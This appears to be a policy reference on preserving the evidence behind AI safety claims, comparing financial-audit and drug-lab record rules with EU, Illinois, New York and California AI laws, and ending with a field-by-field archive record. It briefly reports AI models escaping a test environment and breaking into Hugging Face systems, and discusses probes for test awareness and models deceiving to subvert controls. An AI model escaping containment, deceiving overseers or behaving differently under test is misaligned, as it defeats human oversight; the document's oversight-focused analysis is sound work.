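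A signature from 2026 is still useful as evidence after a weakness is discovered in 2040 if other evidence shows that the signature existed in 2026. The developer can preserve that other evidence by renewing the timestamp while the old method is still secure. It hashes the original root, the signature and the old timestamp together, then has the result timestamped with a stronger method. Someone checking the archive in 2045 can follow the chain of timestamps back and see that each link existed before anyone could have forged it.

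Renewal has to happen before the old method fails. A new timestamp added after that, in 2041, shows only that the signature existed in 2041, when someone could already have forged it.

If the hash function weakens, renewing the timestamp on the old root is not enough, because someone might find a different file with the same hash. The developer has to rehash the original files with a stronger function, which takes little time for 2 TB of weights but is impossible for deleted files. Rehashing the remaining files and the old tree would protect those.

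The log could also shut down, so an archive should include its own copy of the log entry, the hashes that connect the entry to the log's root, and the operator's signature on that root. At least one outside organisation should hold the same copy, because a developer that has lost or altered a file has little reason to preserve evidence of that.

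## Record-keeping rules in financial auditing and drug testing

A cryptographic commitment protects only the files that a developer chooses to commit to. US law already requires some private firms to keep evidence they might prefer to discard. Accounting firms that audit public companies must keep their working papers for seven years, and laboratories that test the safety of new drugs must keep their raw data in an archive with a named person in charge. Under both sets of rules, private firms store the evidence and regulators inspect it. Neither set covers AI models, but both settle questions that an archive of model internals would raise, such as when the file closes and who may read it.

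### Arthur Andersen and the Enron documents

Enron, a Houston energy company audited by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, used thousands of off-the-books entities to overstate its profits and understate its debts. On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million, and six days later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, began to investigate. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002), which quotes a federal indictment, Andersen partners launched a "wholesale destruction of documents" in Houston the next day. Staff allegedly shredded tons of paper, and the effort to delete computer files and emails extended to Portland, Chicago and London.

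Andersen's document retention policy called for destroying documents once they were "no longer useful" for an audit, according to LawFuel's *Did Arthur Andersen take a bad rap for tossing documents*. An in-house lawyer reminded colleagues of the policy that October. The Corporate Counsel Business Journal quotes a partner who told 89 employees that if routine destruction happened the day before a lawsuit, "that's great", because anything of interest would be "gone and irretrievable".

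At the time, no statute clearly required auditors to keep even their basic working papers. Persuading someone else to destroy documents was a crime, but destroying them oneself often was not, so prosecutors charged Andersen with persuading its own staff to destroy documents. A jury convicted the firm. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions did not properly require jurors to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong (eDiscovery Law, *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents*, 2005). By then the firm had shrunk from 28,000 employees to about 200.

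Congress closed both gaps by creating two new crimes in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The first covers anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not started yet. The second covers auditors who wilfully fail to keep their working papers. Congress set maximum sentences of 20 years for the first and 10 years for the second, double what the Senate Judiciary Committee had proposed.

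The first crime is not specific to accounting, so in principle it could apply to an AI developer that deleted activations to obstruct a federal inquiry. But it requires intent, so it would not cover a developer that deletes all activations after 30 days to save space. Only a rule like the second one, which specifies what to keep and for how long, would prevent that loss of evidence.

### The experienced-auditor test

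Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that sets standards for audits of public companies and inspects the firms that perform them. The SEC's *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* requires auditors to keep certain documents they create or receive, but not to create any. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* also requires them to write down what they did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. An AI rule would need to require both creating and keeping records, because a developer that never saved its model's activations would have nothing to retain.

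The PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004) requires an audit file to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work, its results and the conclusions. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The board took the idea of this outside reader from government auditing, where federal auditors had long reviewed audits they had no part in. *AS 1215* reports an objection that only a partner with years of experience could follow everything in a file. The board responded by defining an experienced auditor as someone who reasonably understands auditing and has studied the company's industry and the accounting issues relevant to it.

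For a white-box finding, the equivalent reader might be an interpretability researcher who has never worked for the developer but knows the method and has studied similar models. This test would be too weak on its own, because the reader only has to understand the work, not repeat it. Noël understood the published method for scoring test awareness but could not reproduce its numbers from the description alone.

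Auditors who check a sample of documents can record how they chose the sample instead of copying every document in it. AS 1215 gives the example of every 40th sales invoice from October to December, starting with number 452. A developer could likewise record which tokens it sampled from each transcript. But the company's invoices normally still exist after the audit, while a list of token positions is useful only if the archive also has the activations or the means to recompute them.

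The file must also include significant information that contradicts the auditor's conclusion, and a record of disagreements within the team. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have to keep all three of its measures of test awareness for Fable 5. The board makes an exception for information that looked contradictory but turned out to be wrong or incomplete. This exception works well enough when an auditor can resolve the contradiction by finding a missing invoice. Researchers often cannot tell whether an unfavourable probe is faulty or correct, so a developer that rejects a probe should keep it, along with the reasons for the rejection.

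### Closing the file

An auditor must finish the work by the date it gives the company permission to use the audit report. From that date, the firm has 14 days to assemble the final file and must keep it for seven years. After the 14 days, nobody may delete anything from the file. Auditors can still add documents, but each addition must show the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it.

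If these rules had applied to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, 2026, Anthropic would have had to close the archive by April 21. It would be allowed to delete everything in April 2033, three years before someone tried to check the claims in 2036.

Firms used to have 45 days. The board adopted the shorter deadline in 2024. It applies to firms with more than 100 public clients for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024, and to other firms a year later. CAQ (2023), which represents audit firms, supported the change provided firms had enough time to prepare. The board had already argued in 2004 that documents written long after an audit are likely to be worse, because staff leave and memories fade. Germer (2026) similarly argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that AI oversight begins too late without records made at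 the time.

A firm can still alter its files after the deadline. In February 2025 the PCAOB (2025) announced a settlement with Heber Maughan, an audit partner who had created, modified and backdated working papers after the deadline. Maughan gave inspectors altered papers for five audits in 2020 and 2023 without disclosing the changes. During the board's investigation, Maughan gave its staff the same five sets and altered papers for three more audits, with some changes made more than two years after the deadline. The board permanently barred Maughan from working with registered audit firms and imposed a $10,000 fine. It would have imposed a $75,000 fine but considered Maughan's finances. Maughan neither admitted nor denied the findings.

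Hashes published at the deadline would have exposed the changes, but AS 1215 does not require them. Hashes would not reveal that a document had never entered the file. In one such case, described by the law firm King & Spalding, an audit firm failed to archive more than 40 working papers on a client's computer systems. An inspector could notice such a gap by comparing the file with the audit plan, which is another reason for developers to commit to a list of planned tests in advance.

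It is hard to say how common these failures are. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports better results at the six largest firms, but an overall improvement does not show how often inspectors found incomplete documentation. Enforcement has also slowed. The board finalised 27% fewer actions in 2025 than in 2024, according to a Cornerstone Research count cited by CPA Practice Advisor (2026). Its enforcement order of July 21, 2026 was its first since January (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*). The drop in cases could reflect better conduct or a decision by the board to pursue fewer violations.

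### Archives for drug safety studies

Before testing a new drug on people, companies usually test it on animals or cells. The company that commissions such a study, called its sponsor, often hires an outside laboratory to do the work. Since the late 1970s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated these studies through its Good Laboratory Practice rules, Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

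Laboratories must keep the raw data, the study plan and most specimens as well as the final report. Part 58 defines raw data as the original records that someone would need to reconstruct and evaluate the report. This definition avoids the ambiguity that "raw data" had in the black hole dispute. For a white-box finding, the definition would cover the exact prompts, the transcripts and the score for each token, so a table of percentages would not be enough. It would also cover the activations if nobody could recompute them.

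The rules also require that one named person be responsible for the archive, that only authorised staff enter it, and that an index allow quick retrieval. FindLaw's *Storage and retrieval of records and data* shows that a laboratory may hire a commercial archive, and may store raw data elsewhere if the archive's records refer to the location. A developer could likewise keep several terabytes of weights in its own data centre while an outside archive held the index and the smaller files. FDA's *Records and Reports* compares these rules with international ones from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which add that archives should record all material moving in or out. For model internals, such a log would show who had copied activations from private conversations.

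The retention periods are short. The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 C.F.R. § 58.195 Retention of records* lists several minimum periods and lets the laboratory follow whichever is shortest:

- two years after the FDA approves the application that the study supports
- five years after the sponsor submits the results to the FDA
- two years after the study ends, if nobody submits it

Suppose a sponsor submits a study in 2022 and the FDA approves the drug in 2023. The five-year period runs until 2027, but the laboratory may discard its records in 2025 unless another regulation requires it to keep them longer. Patients could still be taking the drug decades later. An AI developer could also keep using a model after such a period had expired. A better rule would start the retention period when the developer withdraws the model or stops relying on the claim, whichever is later.

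A laboratory has to keep fragile specimens only while their quality is good enough for evaluation, and it never has to keep them longer than its other records. It does not have to keep blood, urine and similar fluids at all. This rule makes sense for tissue, which eventually decays beyond use, but it would be a poor one for model weights that no current machine can run, because programmers may later write software that imitates the old chips.

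*21 C.F.R. Subpart J—Records and Reports* requires a laboratory that goes out of business to transfer its raw data and other archived material to the sponsor's archives, with written notice to the FDA. This saves the records but gives them to the company that profits if the drug looks safe. If an AI evaluator closed under the same rule, its evidence would go to the developer it had been checking, so an independent archive would be a safer recipient.

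### Who holds the evidence, and what happens if it is missing

| | Company audits | Drug safety studies |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | The audit firm | The laboratory, or a commercial archive it hires |
| Who may see it | PCAOB inspectors, the SEC and, in legal proceedings, others | FDA inspectors and the archive's authorised users |
| What starts the clock | Release of the audit report, or the end of the audit under the SEC's rule | Approval, submission or the end of the study |
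| Minimum period | Seven years | Two or five years, whichever period ends first |
| Main penalties | Fines, bans, loss of registration, and prison for wilful destruction | Disqualification of the laboratory |
| If the holder closes | No provision in AS 1215 | Transfer to the sponsor, with notice to the FDA |

Fines for auditors vary widely. Deloitte's Brazilian firm paid $8 million in 2016, then the PCAOB's largest penalty, to settle charges that included false audit reports, altered documents and false testimony (PCAOB, 2016). The FDA can refuse to consider studies from a disqualified laboratory, and it will not consider a study if the laboratory refuses an inspection. The University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* lists a section of the rules on publicising a disqualification. A sponsor that needs approval to sell its drug therefore has a strong commercial reason to choose a laboratory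 with good records. The threat of having studies rejected would have less force against AI developers if they could release models without anyone's approval.

In company audits, the audit firm keeps its own working papers, but the SEC does not require the client to keep everything the auditor looked at. The SEC considered requiring this but dropped the idea after companies and audit firms called it impractical. The same gap would matter more for AI. An evaluator who inspects activations on a developer's computers might leave with only notes. If the developer then deleted the activations, the finding could be impossible to check even if the evaluator's file were complete. An AI rule should therefore cover both the evaluator's records and the developer's.

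### Objections from audit firms

Audit firms said the SEC's retention rule would cost far more than the SEC expected. The SEC had estimated at most one extra hour per client, or about $1.65 million a year for the whole profession. One large firm replied that its existing retention costs of about $4.5 million would double if it had to keep all the financial data it received from clients. The SEC clarified that auditors did not have to copy everything they examined at a client's offices. Another firm expected to pay $1 million at the start and up to $1 million a year afterwards, but the SEC thought its revisions would reduce those costs. The SEC accepted that firms might have to pay for continued access to old technology. The equivalent for an AI developer is the cost of keeping an old model runnable.

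Firms also objected to a draft requirement to keep any document that might "cast doubt" on the auditor's conclusions. One said it could cover every typing error and fleeting disagreement, and another commenter feared that auditors would stop asking legitimate questions. State accountancy boards supported the requirement because their lawyers often received only the documents that backed the final report. The SEC dropped the phrase but kept most of the substance. Auditors must retain information on a significant matter if it is inconsistent with their conclusions. A similar threshold would let a developer delete a mistyped command but not an experiment whose results contradicted the developer's conclusions.

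One audit firm predicted that lawsuits and document requests would raise the annual cost of audits by at least 5% and perhaps by as much as 20%. The SEC called the estimate speculative and added that the law was partly meant to help investigators. The PCAOB had proposed to presume that undocumented work had not been done unless the auditor could prove otherwise. It dropped the presumption after firms worried that courts would adopt it in lawsuits, but auditors still need persuasive evidence of undocumented work, and a spoken explanation is not enough. Under the same standard, a developer whose staff remembered testing 480 probes would need some written trace of the tests.

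Both regimes protect confidential business information by relying on inspection instead of publication. The SEC says that retained audit records stay confidential unless a legal or disciplinary proceeding makes them public. FDA inspectors can copy a laboratory's records, but Part 58 exempts internal quality reviewers' records of the problems they find, which presumably encourages the reviewers to be frank. Regulators writing an AI rule would have to choose between a similar exemption and a duty to preserve disagreements, like the one auditors have. The duty seems better for safety claims, because internal criticism may be the first sign that a finding is wrong.

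The PCAOB's treatment of foreign audits may be the most useful precedent for closed models. The board first wanted the main auditor of a multinational company to hold certain working papers from auditors abroad. Firms objected to the shipping costs and warned of conflicts with foreign law. The final standard lets the papers stay abroad if the main auditor can access them. Before releasing the audit report, the main auditor must obtain and keep a summary that includes the significant risks, the auditors' responses and any important findings that contradict the conclusions. An AI developer could similarly keep its weights and activations while an evaluator held the claim, the file hashes, the test results and the contrary evidence. The evaluator would also need an enforceable right to inspect the rest for the whole retention period. Someone other than the developer should hold an encrypted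 copy of the weights in case the company closes.

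## What AI laws and audit agreements require to be kept

AI laws mostly require developers to keep only their reports, whereas company auditors and drug laboratories must keep the evidence behind theirs. None of the main AI laws in the European Union, Illinois, New York and California appears to require a developer to preserve a model's weights, activations or interpretability tools. A California law signed in September 2026 comes closer to requiring this, but it applies to auditors, who can keep only what developers let them copy.

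### Two sets of duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Most white-box findings concern general-purpose models.

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and quality-management records for ten years after the system goes on the market, and to make them available to national authorities. The documentation must include test logs and signed, dated test reports, but the Act does not list weights or activations. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs a system generates in use for at least six months.

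Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a rule for preserving a model. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but before informing the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This restriction ends once the provider has informed them, and it cannot preserve activations that nobody saved.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review.

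The European Commission, the EU's executive body, regulates general-purpose models. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it request documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API or other technical means. Neither article requires the developer to preserve anything, so if a developer had deleted the model snapshot a finding was based on, the Commission could not examine that snapshot.

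Developers of general-purpose models can follow the European Commission's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. They must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and the Commission's AI Office can request these descriptions. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions, but it is unclear whether the ten-year period applies to those records.

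The incident records are more detailed than the model documentation. They include a root-cause analysis, with a description of the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them. A developer might comply with a summary, but it could hardly write a good one without the transcripts. The drafters justify early record-keeping by noting that such information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns of an incident.

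The code mentions activations only as something evaluators may need to see. Signatories give evaluation teams, including outside ones, access to activations "as appropriate", but do not have to save what the teams examined. They must not store the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission. This rule stops developers from studying the tests, but it can leave the evaluator with the only copy of the prompts and the developer with the only copy of the model. A later checker would need both, so the evaluator should either archive its own prompts or let the developer keep a sealed copy.

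Signatories also promise that their evaluations will be reproducible. They can show this by giving the AI Office the evaluation data, the code and details of the computing environment, which would cover much of what someone needs to recompute the results. But they can instead offer other evidence, such as a successful peer review, and so comply without depositing anything.

### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

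Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, with approval from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The law, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies its strictest rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. From January 1, 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

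The developer must keep the full audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Since the audit covers a company, not a single model, it is unclear whether the five years start when the developer withdraws one model or its last one. A separate rule requires developers to keep, for five years, any text they redact from published documents.

The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, but it doesn't have to include that information. The act doesn't expressly require anyone to keep the underlying evidence. It gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may forbid the auditor from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing anything. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive a redacted copy of the report.

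Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, such standards require auditors to keep a file that an experienced outsider can follow. If Illinois read the phrase that way, an auditor could be required to keep evidence that the developer had forbidden it to copy. But no generally accepted standard for auditing frontier models exists yet, so the phrase may add little to auditors' duties at first.

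The act mentions weights only as something to protect from theft and tampering. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The listed violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but not failure to keep a report. A developer that promised in its framework to keep the evidence behind its safety claims would therefore risk a fine for deleting it.

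### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. It would not have required them to keep the model itself. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53 and seem to have removed the record-keeping requirements.

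California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), refers to building "a robust and transparent evidence environment", but the law relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. Like Illinois, California requires developers to keep the text they redact for five years. Large developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or less if someone is in imminent danger (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The attorney general or the state's emergency services office may share the reports with other parts of government, but the public cannot obtain them through records requests.

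ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer. They say SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. But they add that California needs stronger evaluators and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also consider it an open question how detailed developers' frameworks should be. California could have developers state in them what evidence supports each safety claim and how long they will keep it.

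California's governor signed two more bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, on September 9, 2026 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The bills regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, along with "any documentation necessary to demonstrate the basis of the results". An early analysis by the California State Assembly describes a narrower duty to keep only the documents given to the client, before legislators added the evidence behind the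 results.

The documentation for an audit that relied on a probe could include the prompts, the scores and perhaps the activations. But an auditor might confirm only that the company had a procedure for testing its models, without examining the probe. The law also gives auditors no right to take copies, though it requires them to report any material gaps in their evidence or access, so a later reader would at least know what was missing. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional rules on reports and independence, but they too must keep the evidence for ten years.

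SB 813 creates a separate status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set the criteria by January 1, 2028. When the agency considers suspending one of these organizations, it must consider any failure to keep "adequate documentation". The law does not define "adequate", so the agency could decide that adequate documentation includes the inputs, scores and tools behind a white-box finding.

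### What would survive in one example

Suppose a large developer releases a general-purpose model on March 1, 2029, and supports its safety claims with a probe. An auditor finishes checking the company on September 1, 2029, and the developer withdraws the model on March 1, 2031. For the table, suppose also that the developer has signed the EU code, that the audit counts under both Illinois and California law, and that each retention period starts at the most natural date.

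| Rule | Who keeps what | Who may inspect it | May be discarded from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer keeps descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety measures | The AI Office | March 2039 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer keeps the full audit report | State officials, with redactions | March 2036 |
| Illinois SB 315 and California SB 53 | The developer keeps text redacted from documents published at release | Not specified | March 2034 |
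| California AB 1405 | The auditor keeps its report and the documentation behind the results | The state agency, when it investigates the auditor | September 2039 |
| All of the above | Nobody has to keep the weights, and only the auditor might have to keep activations | – | Weights: any time |

The developer could delete the weights on the day it withdrew the model. The documents would remain for another eight years, but nobody could rerun the test they describe.

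### Evidence after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the EU's AI Office. According to a separate LawAI commentary, it is much less clear whether the laws in California, New York and Illinois required a report.

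A mandatory incident report might still leave investigators with little to examine. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, argues that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. The Illinois act supports this argument. It gives a developer 72 hours to provide the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It does not stop the developer from retraining the model or deleting the transcripts afterwards, although deleting them to obstruct a federal investigation could still be a crime.

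Model internals could matter a great deal in such an investigation. One type of incident in the Illinois act is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls. Investigators would want to know whether the model's activations represented the action as deceptive, as Anthropic tried to determine for the leaked database answer. They would need the transcript and either the exact model snapshot or activations saved at the time.

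A preservation rule for incidents could build on Article 73(6). A developer that learned of an incident would have to immediately preserve the model snapshot, transcripts, system logs and any monitoring scores until a regulator allowed their deletion. This would cost less than archiving everything because serious incidents are rare. The rule would work only if the developer still had those files when it learned of the incident, so it would also need to set a minimum period for keeping routine logs.

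Examining the evidence can be expensive too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in API credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and that METR used a model from the same family as the one in the attack. Without such help, an investigator might not be able to afford the work, even if every file survived.

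### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies under private agreements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

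These arrangements could give assessors much better access to model internals than any of the laws above guarantees, but it is less clear whether they may keep evidence after they leave. The announced terms deal mainly with access and publication, and a right to publish a conclusion does not include a right to keep the activations that support it.

An agreement could solve this as the rule for foreign audits does: the files would stay with the developer, and the assessor would keep hashes and a right to return. The agreement would also need to cover what happens if the developer ends the relationship, since a developer may not renew the contract of an assessor who criticizes it.

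More such agreements may follow soon. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors' deadline, and could still include a rule on what companies must keep.

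### Four routes to a requirement

A statute could bind every large developer and create both a right of inspection and a penalty. But statutes are often vague, and a developer can satisfy a duty to keep "documentation" with a description of a test. A useful statute would specifically require developers to keep the weights, exact inputs, outputs, scores and tools behind a safety claim. Illinois lets developers comply with a designated federal law instead of its own. The conditions for designation cover audits and incident reports but not retention, so a federal law with no retention rule could replace the Illinois one.

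An auditing standard can go into more detail than a law and is easier to revise. SB 813 requires California's agency to set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and these groups could draft a list of files to keep. A standard binds the auditor directly, but it binds the developer only through the threat of an unfavourable report. Illinois requires an audit every year but does not require the result to be favourable.

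Contracts are probably the fastest way to require developers to keep model internals, because they don't need new legislation. A government department or a large customer could buy access to a model on the condition that the developer keeps the purchased version and the evidence for its safety claims. Such a contract could cover weights and activations. But normally only the parties can enforce it, outsiders may never see its terms, and it may offer little protection if the developer goes bankrupt.

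A regulator would have the most leverage if it required the archive before release, because the developer could not launch the model until the archive was ready. An outsider could also test the archive while the original researchers were still there, which is the best time to do it. US Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but it is not law. A requirement tied to release would not cover models that a company uses only internally or evidence it produces after launch.

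A statute seems best suited to setting the basic duty to archive, the retention period and the right to inspect, because developers could otherwise opt out. An auditing standard could then list the files and tolerances. Contracts could set these requirements until both exist.

### The case against a mandate

Storing a trillion-weight model for ten years would cost a few thousand dollars at most, so storage costs are a weak objection for developers with revenue of more than $500 million. Staff time is a better objection, because somebody has to label the files, answer auditors' questions and keep old software working. A rule covering every experiment would be very burdensome, so it makes more sense to limit the duty to claims that a developer publishes or uses to justify a release.

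Security is a more serious problem. Every additional copy of the weights is another target for thieves, and a model with dangerous capabilities may remain dangerous after it is retired. The EU code already requires signatories to encrypt unreleased weights and keep a register of everywhere they are stored. Requiring developers to send copies to several auditors would make both harder. It would be safer to require the developer to keep one encrypted offline copy, and to use proofs of retrievability to check that it still exists. For the highest-stakes models, an outside custodian could hold a second copy in case the developer closed, but should not hold the decryption key alone.

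Privacy law can require developers to delete data that an archive would keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and activations can reveal the conversations they came from. The code of practice's five-year period for incident records applies "without prejudice" to such laws, so they take precedence. The GDPR makes an exception for data that a company must process under a legal obligation. A statutory duty to keep evidence might therefore give a developer firmer grounds for doing so than a voluntary promise would. Legislators should still use that exception sparingly, because most safety claims could be supported with synthetic conversations or those of users who had agreed to long-term storage.

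A mandate could also tie developers to immature methods. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both California bills because national and international AI standards were still developing. The concern is reasonable for interpretability. A law written in 2024 might have required developers to archive SAE features, yet Anthropic relied much less on SAEs in its June 2026 system card than it had in April. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by requiring developers to keep whatever tool a claim depends on, instead of naming a specific one. Weights, inputs and outputs will remain useful whatever method comes next.

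The hardest objection to answer seems to be that if only white-box findings triggered an archiving duty, developers could avoid the work and the legal exposure by publishing fewer of them. Anthropic would carry a heavier burden than competitors that disclose less about their models' internals. A fairer rule would cover all the evidence behind a safety claim, including ordinary behavioural tests. Even then, a developer could make fewer or vaguer claims, unless the law also required it to state what evidence it relied on when deciding to release the model.

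## An archive record for one safety claim, field by field

Laws that require "documentation" let developers decide which files to keep. Writing out the full record for one claim shows what that decision involves. Some researchers already archive much of what belongs in such a record, and four papers from the second half of 2026 are unusually open about what was left out or lost.

### What recent papers kept and lost

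A list of hashes covers only the files someone added to it. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained a small language model twice and recorded its internals at every step to see when different parts of it specialise. Their ledger contains SHA-256 hashes of the files behind their claims. They report that it doesn't cover some tables from the first run, which are still on the training server, and that some audit files cited in their reports are missing. They also found that the archived file ranks neurons by a different method from the one in their protocol, and the two methods produce different lists. A hash can't reveal this kind of mismatch. They also cannot fully explain the differences between their two runs. The runs used different number formats, but nobody has confirmed whether other settings differed.

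A model's name doesn't reliably identify its weights, because the owner of an open model can replace its files and keep the name. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested whether AI agents answer correctly because they come across the answer during the test. They recorded the software versions, number format and GPU, and linked each main result to the archived data behind it. They also recomputed the hashes of all 12 transcript files, and every one matched. But their saved settings list three open models without a fixed revision for each, so they do not claim that someone who downloads the models later will get identical weights.

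Activations are often the first thing researchers leave out. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, trained probes to predict which of a model's answers to maths problems were wrong. They published their code and the probes' scores, which are enough to recompute the reported figures on an ordinary processor. They left out the activations, the raw answers and the weights because of their size and the original providers' terms. Anyone with a suitable GPU can regenerate the activations, but the model's answers may differ. Even when the model always picked its most likely token, only about 47% of its outputs were identical between runs.

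Gulati and Wunder now use three automatic checks, each of which they added after a failure:

- The program stops if it cannot rebuild the original prompt exactly, because it might otherwise read activations at the wrong token.
- Each saved row of activations includes a fingerprint of the text it came from.
- The program compares the shape of the activations with the model's design. It had once assumed the wrong size for the model's attention heads (small units within each layer) and cut them in half without any warning.

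They could not use files saved before these checks existed, so they had to drop two earlier models from the paper.

*Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) audits the author's own benchmark, which compared how well AI models describe chest X-rays when given prompt A or prompt B. For one model, Claude, a programming error caused all 60 calls to use a third prompt, C. The file names, progress messages and results table still had the labels A and B.

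Kozłowski could correct some of the arithmetic. The original analysis had deleted missing results and then matched the rest by position, so later rows compared different patients or findings. Matching them by case and finding changed the main test statistic from 154.73 to 182.29. But the prompts had never been compared, which no re-analysis could fix, so Kozłowski withdrew the benchmark's performance claims. If the program had hashed the prompt it actually sent with each call, identical hashes for A and B would have made the error obvious.

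### The record

Suppose a developer reports in 2026 that a probe at layer 40 detected test awareness in 9% of 10,000 transcripts. The model is the size of Kimi K2, with 61 layers. Each transcript is 10,000 tokens long, and a second AI model plays the user. The developer, the model and all the numbers are invented. The design of the record is this reference's own synthesis, not an existing standard.

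| Field | Entry in the example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, counting rule and threshold | 900 of 10,000 transcripts have an average score above 2.0 over the model's own tokens. Of 1,000 ordinary conversations, 10 do | A checker uses another rule and gets another percentage |
| Weights | Hash of snapshot 17, in BF16. The public model is snapshot 19, after more safety training | Someone tests another model with the same name |
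| Tokenizer, template and prompts | Hashes of the tokenizer and template, the exact tokens the model received, and the readable text | The template inserts a new date, or nobody can look for cues in the text |
| Layer and capture point | Output of layer 40, counting from 0, after all GPUs have combined their results | The checker reads a neighbouring layer or a partial sum |
| Probe and training data | The probe's direction, and 2,000 training prompts labelled "test" or "ordinary" | Someone reverses the labels, or the probe detects something else |
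| Code and environment | The code, its software libraries, and the model that played the user | The code no longer runs, or a new simulated user changes the result |
| Hardware and batch settings | 32 H100 GPUs and how they divide the model, 16 transcripts per batch, names of the kernels | The checker mistakes rounding for a different model |
| Reference activations and tolerance | Layer-40 activations for 200 transcripts. Faithful reruns differ by up to 0.5% | Nobody can tell how close is close enough |
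| Analyses tried and rejected | Probes at all 61 layers and three counting rules, with each result | The developer reports only the most convenient number |
| Signatories | The researcher, an internal reviewer and an outside auditor, with dates | Someone backdates the record, or nobody is responsible for it |
| Access and retention | Auditors may inspect everything until ten years after the model's withdrawal. A custodian takes over if the company closes | The evidence still exists but no outsider can see it, or the developer deletes it early |

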